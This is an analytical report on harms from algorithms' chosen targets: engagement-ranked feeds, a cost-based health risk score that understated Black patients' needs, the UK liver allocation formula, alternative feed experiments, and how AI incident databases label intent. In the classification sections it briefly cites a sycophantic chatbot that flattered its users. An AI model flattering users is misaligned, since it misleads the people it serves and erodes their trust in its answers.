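The thought experiment shows that these features do little harm without content that people want to see, but it doesn't rule out that they add to the harm when such content is present. Similarly, bar staff who refill glasses without asking would create no alcoholics if they served only water, but the practice may matter when they serve alcohol.

Masnick and Goldman's criticism would be harder to answer in a case about outrage. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain, whereas engagement ranking selects which posts people see. A plaintiff who blamed a feed for spreading outrage would have to challenge that selection, which is much closer to a newspaper editor's work than infinite scroll is. The Los Angeles verdict is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat such a case, even if it is upheld on appeal.

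### From an employee's warning to a company's knowledge

Internal documents can refute a claim that nobody had thought of a harm. An employee's warning does not by itself show that the company knew, but documents can also show when the warning reached someone with the power to act on it, and what that person did.

The surviving warnings may not be typical. Gizmodo describes the leaked documents on Facebook's ranking as "unfiltered, if fragmented". Suppose a company's staff write 200 warnings a year and 20 turn out to be right. A reader who later sees only those 20 will think the managers ignored obvious dangers, but the managers also received 180 warnings that were wrong. To judge them fairly, the reader would need to see those 180 too, and have some idea of how well supported each warning was.

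The answer also depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. If a court combines the knowledge of all employees, as the 1987 American ruling did, Facebook knew about the "unhealthy side effects" when its data scientists wrote their memo. If a court counts only what was known by people who could change the ranking, the clearest date is April 2020, when Stepanov described her briefing of Zuckerberg. Even that evidence is second-hand, because it is her account of what he said.

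When Facebook's staff warned about the ranking, they had good evidence of which posts it rewarded and how publishers and parties responded, but much less evidence that it made users dislike their political opponents. The experiment on Facebook during the 2020 election did not detect that effect. From April 2020 at the latest, it is reasonable to call the extra outrage in Facebook's feeds an accepted side effect, but the documents do not support the same conclusion about lasting hatred between voters.

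A lack of internal warnings is not evidence that a company is innocent. Facebook's record is unusually full partly because the company employed researchers to look for problems and journalists obtained the researchers' memos. A company that expects such memos to appear in court has a reason to commission less research, although the Digital Services Act limits how far large platforms in the EU can do this.

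## Would a different target have avoided the harm?

A company that knew about a harm can still argue that it had no better option. If its designers could have chosen a less harmful target without giving up much, the harm looks like a correctable error, or like a choice if they knew about the alternative. If every alternative would have sacrificed something people value, the harm looks more like a trade-off. The answer differs among the health score, the formula that allocates donated livers in the UK, and social media feeds.

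### What the health score predicted

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and outputs and knew exactly what it predicted, whereas outsiders usually have to guess how a commercial algorithm works.

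The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict the total cost of each patient's care in the following year. In machine learning, the quantity a model learns to predict, here cost, is called its label. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

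A score is well calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here R is the score, Y is the outcome and E means the average. A score can pass this test for one outcome and fail it for another, as this one did.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
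| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same scores had nearly the same costs, so the score predicted costs, as specified, about equally well for both groups. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

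The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. The gap was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

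Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Poorer patients may still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system. In a trial in Oakland, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white one. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted spending accurately was bound to understate Black patients' needs.

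To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is an ideal, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not be available when calculating a real score.

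### What a new label achieved

A more realistic test is to train new models on the same data and change only the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict total cost, another to predict avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and a third to predict how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

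| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, although it left them far below 46.5%. The illness model captured less of total costs than the total-cost model did, but this matters little because such programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and it captured almost as much avoidable cost. Even a hospital that cared only about money should have preferred to predict avoidable cost, because doing so captured more of the spending the programme could prevent. It also selected about 50% more Black patients than predicting total cost did.

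A better target was therefore available with few drawbacks. Whether the developer made an error or a choice depends on what it knew, and before 2019 an error seems more likely because predicting cost was normal practice. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, which could not have exposed the problem.

Keeping the same label and relying on doctors' judgement would have achieved little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within groups with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within those groups would have given 26.9%.

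The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then changed only the model's label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to use an improved label in a future version of the product. The 84% comes from recalculating scores on existing data, so it does not show that any hospital has selected patients this way or that anyone's health improved.

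Later researchers have used the case to study how developers could catch such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a tool called AEquity on health care claims, with the same three candidate labels. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, was enough to identify the least biased label. A developer could run this check before launch, but only if it had collected data for a label other than cost.

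*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects who is selected in the same case. That choice matters to a developer who has no better label than cost. Past spending is an obvious input because it helps to predict future spending. But it may also train the model to recognize patients who tend to receive little care, and so make the score worse at finding the sickest.

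The programme should maximise how much each patient would benefit, and illness is itself a proxy for that. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, which isn't always true. The UK's liver scheme predicts benefit directly, but it has run into other difficulties.

### The five-year limit in the UK's liver score

Until 2018 a donated liver in the UK went first to the local transplant centre, which gave it to the sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, then introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. It offers most livers from donors who have died of brain death to whichever patient in the country is likely to gain the most from that particular liver. Its formula uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor:

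benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival on the waiting list

Both quantities cover only the next five years. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes how statisticians built the two survival models from national records and simulated the new system on patients whose data they had not used to build the models.

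The limit matters most for people who could expect to live a long time after a transplant. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 40 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without and 12 years with. Over a lifetime, the transplant would add 37.6 years for the younger patient and 11.3 for the older. If only the first five years count, it would add 2.6 years for the younger patient and 4.3 for the older, so the older patient comes first.

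The same pattern appeared when researchers applied the formula to 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. The median benefit was 706 days for patients aged 25 to 49 and 1,317 days for those aged 60 or over, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same for both, at 1,573 and 1,599 days, because neither could exceed five years. The gap came from predicted survival on the waiting list, which was 861 days for younger patients and 263 days for older ones.

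A longer horizon would therefore correct only part of the problem. It would credit younger patients with the decades they might gain, but it would not fix any errors in the formula's predictions of how soon people die while waiting. The records behind those predictions may be biased.

In August 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients were waiting on average 156 days longer than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible. Some evidence supported this, since deaths on the waiting list fell in the short term after the scheme began and became more even across age groups.

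PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, says the designers used five years because they had no longer-term data. PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that people often develop in their twenties or thirties. The lack of longer-term data was a reasonable excuse in 2018, but it weakens each year as data accumulate.

The groups also objected that the score is based on survival and leaves out quality of life on the waiting list. One patient waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Another itched so constantly that they could hardly sleep. Neither problem gives a patient much priority if the patient is likely to survive.

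NHS Blood and Transplant has adjusted the formula several times. In October 2022 it updated the estimates, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The patient groups mention another adjustment, meant to correct an unintended effect on people with liver cancer, and ask whether it worked.

An official review proposed going further. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft from September 2025, describes the main recommendations:

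- Base the score on need, with quality of life as one of the measures.
- Stop using age as an unadjusted variable.
- Let patients appeal against their priority.

The charity also complained that NHS Blood and Transplant had not made some changes its advisers had agreed more than five years earlier. The organisation's *Medical Director Bulletin* has since announced that the review is complete and that implementation comes next.

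Unlike the health score, the liver score has no clearly better alternative. Counting a whole lifetime would favour the young, and some older patients who now live would die. Ranking by need would partly restore the previous system, in which a liver could go to somebody too ill to gain much from it. The age gap is in this sense a trade-off. The delay in making agreed corrections is harder to defend, because nobody benefits from it.

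### Five alternative feeds

Researchers can test other targets for social media by changing what people see. The largest such test is reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested five algorithms, three chosen through a competition and two of their own, at the same time on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension intercepted the posts each platform was about to show and reordered, replaced or added to them within half a second. Each of the 9,386 participants had either one of the five algorithms or the platform's normal ranking throughout.

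The last column gives the change in affective polarisation in standard deviations. The researchers measured this polarisation by comparing people's feelings about the other party with their feelings about their own.

| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion or reasoning | Not significant |
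| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 |

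Across all five algorithms, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. That gap has grown by around 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but the researchers found no effect on empathy for opponents, support for political violence, knowledge of the news or well-being.

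These effects are small, and the evidence for them is not especially strong. Stray and colleagues planned to examine ten main outcomes, enough that one or two can pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though dropout rates were similar across the algorithms. The result is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues had already found a shift of similar size on X with a similar browser extension. A platform might also achieve a larger effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, whereas most people read social media on their phones, and it gave politicians and journalists no reason to post differently.

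The effect on use was just as small. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X implies that its own ranking was not the best possible for holding people's attention. On X, at least, changing the ranking could reduce polarisation without reducing engagement. Engagement apparently did fall slightly on Facebook, though the extension could not detect whether people had moved to their phones.

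Participants also reported on their experiences of each platform, such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. A combined rating of these experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064), which both brought in posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Lowering toxic posts while raising constructive ones reduced polarisation without a significant fall in this rating, which makes it the most promising of the five.

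### Quieter extremes and stated values

The Bluesky experiment described earlier tested a third feed, which its designers called "diversified extremity". It showed fewer posts from people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Northwestern University reports that people with this feed saw less toxic and outraged content than people with the engagement feed, and judged more accurately what others considered acceptable to post. After the election they also enjoyed Bluesky more.

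That is evidence against the idea that people need outrage to enjoy a feed. But a commercial platform might accept that finding and still reject the feed, because enjoyment is different from time spent or advertising sold.

Another approach is to ask users what they care about. Milli and colleagues asked about one tweet at a time, which would be impractical for a whole platform. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) instead asked about 19 general values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, achievement and novelty. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, the user sets a weight for each value, and the software combines the ratings and weights into a score for each post.

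In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw their own X feed ranked both ways and could pick out the version based on their values, though less reliably when they had adjusted many values at once. The two rankings had little in common. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means reversed orders. The rankings agreed on the order of any two posts only about 53% of the time.

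Such a large difference means that platforms have real alternatives to engagement ranking, but it doesn't show whether people would be happier with them or would keep using a feed built from what they say they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. When asked to design a feed for an imaginary person, they left room for entertainment but made a feed they considered better and more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. Because the study included only people whose clicks contradicted their stated wishes, it cannot show how common the contradiction is.

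### New targets are proxies too

Every replacement described here is another proxy, so Goodhart's law still applies. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has recorded, so a patient with five illnesses who rarely sees a doctor may have only three on record. Black patients in the hospital data made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker, so the new label may still understate their needs, though by less than cost does.

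Measures of good conversation are less reliable. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance but dropped the idea because their software mostly detected long comments. They also stopped penalising profanity after finding that the software flagged too many constructive posts. For Diverse Approval, a language model estimated how much an average Democrat and an average Republican would value each post, from 1 to 5, and the score was the lower of the two estimates. A post rated 5 and 1 therefore scored lower than one rated 3 and 3. Nobody systematically checked the estimates against the views of real Democrats and Republicans.

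These measures worked acceptably while nobody was trying to exploit them. If X adopted Diverse Approval, campaigners would soon learn what the model scores as common ground. Somebody also has to decide what deserves a lower rank. A rule against moral outrage demotes cruel mockery but may also demote a truthful post about police violence. Ranking feeds by each user's own values partly avoids this, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a platform or government could use the same tools to impose its values on everyone.

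### Who loses from a better target

When places are limited, giving one to a new patient means taking one from somebody else. In a programme with 1,000 places, switching from the total-cost label to the illness label would raise the number of Black patients from 141 to 267, and 126 other patients would lose their places. Those patients would on average have fewer active conditions, which is a good reason for the change but may not console them. In liver allocation, a patient who misses out on a transplant because of such a change can die.

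Feeds have no fixed number of places, but some people can still end up worse off when the average improves. Researchers would see a mean improvement of 1.5 points if everyone improved by 1.5, or if 60% of people improved by 5 points and 40% got worse by 3.75. To tell these cases apart, they would need to look for groups who react differently, and an experiment that can barely detect the average effect has little chance of finding them.

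### What a company would give up

A change that makes little difference to users can lose a company a lot of money. Suppose people spend 30 minutes a day on a platform that earns $100 billion a year from advertising. If they spent 22 seconds less, a fall of about 1.2%, and revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose $1.2 billion a year. Facebook's managers were protecting something valuable to them when they would not extend a change to the whole feed if it materially reduced interactions.

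That makes the decision a trade-off for the company, but the company would lose the revenue while the public is exposed to the outrage. It is also unclear whether the company would lose revenue at all. Companies change their rankings when they expect to gain by it, as X did when it boosted replies to friends. The alternative feeds increased the time people spent on X, but nobody outside the company can tell whether advertising revenue would also have risen. The company could find out by running the same test on phones and using its own revenue figures. A platform that says a calmer feed would cost too much should be able to show the results of such a test.

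## Can people sorting incidents tell the categories apart?

Internal memos, audits and experiments can settle how to classify a single case, but people who sort hundreds of incidents usually have only a few news reports on each. The table places five cases from earlier sections in four published classification schemes. An asterisk marks a published placement, and the rest are inferences from each scheme's definitions.

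| Case | CSET mechanism | MIT intent label | Critch and Russell's type | Raji and colleagues' failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement feed | Integration harm | Unintentional, then intentional once the company expects the harm | "Worse than expected", then "willful indifference" | No clear label |
| Cost-based health score | AI failure | Unintentional | "Worse than expected" | Design failure |
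| Staff scheduling | Integration harm* | Intentional* | "Willful indifference", if the company expected widespread hardship | No clear label |
| Pricing algorithms | Integration harm | Unintentional, unless the firms expected high prices | Diffusion of responsibility | No clear label |
| Sycophantic chatbot | AI failure | Unintentional | "Worse than expected" | Design failure |

Only two of the 20 placements come from the schemes' own users, and those two conflict. Hoffmann labelled the Starbucks case unintentional, while MIT's labelling software classed it as intentional. The schemes are most consistent with each other on the health score and the chatbot, where the makers presumably did not want the result. They are least consistent where the system served its owner well and harmed someone else.

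The health score also shows that the boundary between AI failure and integration harm is unclear in CSET's scheme. Its biased output makes it an AI failure, like Hoffmann's example of COMPAS, a program that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Yet Hoffmann describes Amazon's vaccine search results as "ranking bias" and classes them as integration harm. Anyone who used the integration harm count to estimate how often working systems hurt people would leave out the health score.

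### What the counts include

Hoffmann derived the six mechanisms from incidents that CSET had not chosen at random, then tested them on a random sample of 200. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents. Another 48 involved either harm by design or misuse, but Hoffmann could not tell which, because reports seldom identify the underlying model. For example, a fake nude image might come from an app built to make such images or from a general image generator. Hoffmann's chart includes integration harm, but the discussion does not give its count.

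When a case could be either harm by design or integration harm, Hoffmann's brief presumes that the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This raises the count for integration harm and lowers the count for harm by design. Suppose 30 working systems have hurt people. The evidence shows that the harm was intended in five cases and unintentional in 10, and there is no evidence either way in the other 15. Hoffmann's rule gives 25 cases of integration harm and five of harm by design. The opposite presumption would give 10 cases of integration harm and 20 of harm by design.

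The rule against accusing a company of malice without evidence is fair, but it makes the statistics look more certain than they are. The chart shows that 48 incidents might belong to either of two classes, but it has no similar bar for incidents that Hoffmann classed as integration harm only because nobody knew what the company wanted.

MIT's labels split incidents more evenly. The AI Incident Database lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as "other". These 988 incidents are only part of the database, which had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

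Filtering by these labels cannot isolate side effects, because the unintentional class also includes malfunctions, and the intentional class can include side effects that a company foresaw.

The labels also don't show whose intention they describe. The database lists AI as the main cause of 699 incidents. In the whole database, 560 incidents are labeled "unintentional" and 12 "other", so at least 127 of the 699 must be labeled both "AI" and "intentional". This combination could mean that a company expected the harm, that a user sought it, or that a system seemed to pursue a harmful goal.

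The small number of "other" labels is suspicious too. Slattery and colleagues could not determine the intent of 31% of the risks they classified from published documents, whereas the software labeled about 1% of incidents "other". The intent behind an incident, such as a deepfake scam, may be clearer than the intent behind an abstract risk, but the software may also be assigning intent without enough evidence.

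In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a language model summarises the reports on each incident and assigns the labels in the same step. It also writes a short justification so a person can check its reasoning. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points. He did not give an error rate for intent, and advised readers to treat any trends in the data as illustrative until further validation.

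### How often coders agree

Two coders can agree often by luck, so researchers usually correct for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two people assigned MIT's intent labels at random, in the proportions found in the database, they would agree about 50% of the time, so 80% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.6. Correcting for chance matters even more for MIT's timing label. Because 958 of the 988 incidents happened after deployment, random labels would agree about 94% of the time.

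In a small test described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified 10 incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on joint answers. Eight language models classified the same incidents. On the taxonomy that includes intent, every model matched the joint answers more often than the experts had initially matched each other.

We can learn little about agreement on intent from this result, because MIT combined intent with two other labels, the entity responsible and the timing. Suppose the experts agreed on timing for all 10 incidents, on the entity for eight and on intent for six. Their combined agreement would be 80%, even though their agreement on intent would be only slightly better than chance. For this taxonomy, MIT also used the percentage of matches without correcting for chance. A model can score higher than the experts' agreement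 with each other either because it is good at the task or because the experts often disagreed.

The closest available measurement comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Two of the researchers independently coded each incident. On a random sample of 150, before they resolved their differences, their agreement was 0.73 on the kind of harm and 0.67 on the kind of failure behind it. These scores are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional.

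Coders agreed least on a few boundaries, including the one between improper and malicious use. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) defines improper use as relying on AI for work that needs professional skill without properly checking the output, and malicious use as using AI to facilitate harm to others. A lawyer who submits invented cases to a court fits the first definition if the lawyer failed to check them, and perhaps the second if the lawyer knew they were false. The document is the same either way, so the coder has to judge what the lawyer knew.

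Li and colleagues asked directly whether the harm was intentional in each of 499 incidents. Their two coders resolved every disagreement through discussion, but Li and colleagues do not report how often the coders initially disagreed. CSET designed an earlier harm taxonomy partly to reduce variation between coders, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) lists this variation as a continuing challenge.

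Coders can agree well on questions other than intent. *Whose Risks Count?*, the study of 1,901 incidents, did not code intent. It used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as its main coder, and on a sample of 100 incidents the model's labels matched a human coder's with a kappa of 0.92. A smaller Claude model recoded a tenth of the incidents, and the two models' agreement was 0.88–0.90 on the type of risk but 0.73–0.80 on whether the harm arose in the system, in its use or in society. The comparison with a human is better evidence because two models from one company may share the same mistakes.

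These results suggest that coders can usually agree on what happened but find it harder to agree on why. Nobody appears to have published a separate figure for how well coders agree on intent across a large set of incidents, so the reliability of counts such as MIT's 560 and 416 is unknown.

### Harm that never becomes an event

Even if people sorting incidents agreed perfectly, they could not classify harm that never enters a database. Li and colleagues point out that both databases they used define an incident as a single event, and that one also requires the event to be "sudden". Harm that builds up over months or years is unlikely to qualify. Hoffmann's count also leaves out such harms, including the effects of AI companions on human relationships.

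The difficulty is greatest when the harm shows up only in averages. A caller in Chicago who waited an extra minute for the police could not have known that gunshot alerts had caused the delay, nor could a patient passed over because of the health score have known that an equally sick patient with higher past costs had received a higher score. Researchers found both effects by comparing large groups, and without their work journalists would have had little to report. Users of the sycophantic chatbot, however, could see that it was flattering them and post screenshots.

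Companies' disclosures might fill part of the gap. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* compares incidents with the filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of "system failures" but only 2% of "social system harms", which include damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Neither the company's filing before this incident nor the one after it mentioned that type of risk.

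Companies might mention some risks more often than others, regardless of their incidents. To check, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year. With random matches, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%.

A plausible explanation is that an injured customer can sue, but no particular person can sue over a coarser public debate, so investors have little reason to worry about it. The study cannot confirm this because it did not measure what incidents cost companies. The 2% is also not a disclosure rate for side effects, because "social system harms" include deliberate disinformation and "system failures" include attacks on working systems.

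Filings could still help show when a company knew about a risk. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, mostly crashes involving driver assistance, so it could hardly call that kind of accident unforeseen. But a company may know about a risk without disclosing it. Meta had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand for only 4% of its social system harms, although Facebook's staff had been writing about the side effects of its ranking since 2018. Disclosures are also often vague, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

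### What a record would need

Three kinds of evidence would make the categories much easier to separate:

- The written objective, including the exact quantity the system predicts or rewards, would let a coder distinguish a malfunction from a side effect. News reports usually give only a general purpose. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) notes that a system's broad goal is normally easy to find in reports, but that they may contain little technical detail. "Selects patients for extra care" describes a model that predicts illness as well as one that predicts cost.
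- Test results would show whether the system met its objective and which harms its makers had looked for. OpenAI's launch tests, for example, would show that the company had not measured sycophancy.
- A dated record of warnings and responses would separate a harm that nobody foresaw from one that managers accepted. It should identify who received each warning.

Of the real cases in the table, Facebook's feed comes closest to having all three, but only because someone leaked the company's documents. OpenAI published much of this evidence about its chatbot, but outsiders have to trust its account. The public record on Starbucks contains far less, so a coder has to use newspaper interviews with its staff to infer what the company expected.

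Official reporting forms do not reliably collect this evidence. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", which is hard to answer if the system worked. It also focuses on harm to users, who would not include people waiting for the police in Chicago. The OECD's framework covers more of the people affected and includes the question of whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving records of design changes, risk assumptions and approvals as well as technical logs. For a working system with a harmful target, those organisational records matter most because the logs may contain nothing unusual.

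Better records would not resolve disagreements about definitions, such as the one between Hoffmann and MIT over Starbucks. A database could avoid these by replacing the single intent label with separate entries for whether anyone sought the harm, who expected it and from what date. Each entry could also show uncertainty, as the 2022 taxonomy does by labelling causes "known" or "potential". Hoffmann likewise suggests that future work should divide intent more finely.

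Companies have a strong reason not to create such records. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped companies would share incident data, but few have. He now advises them to collect it internally and have their lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That might make products safer, but it would leave outsiders with less evidence of what the company knew.
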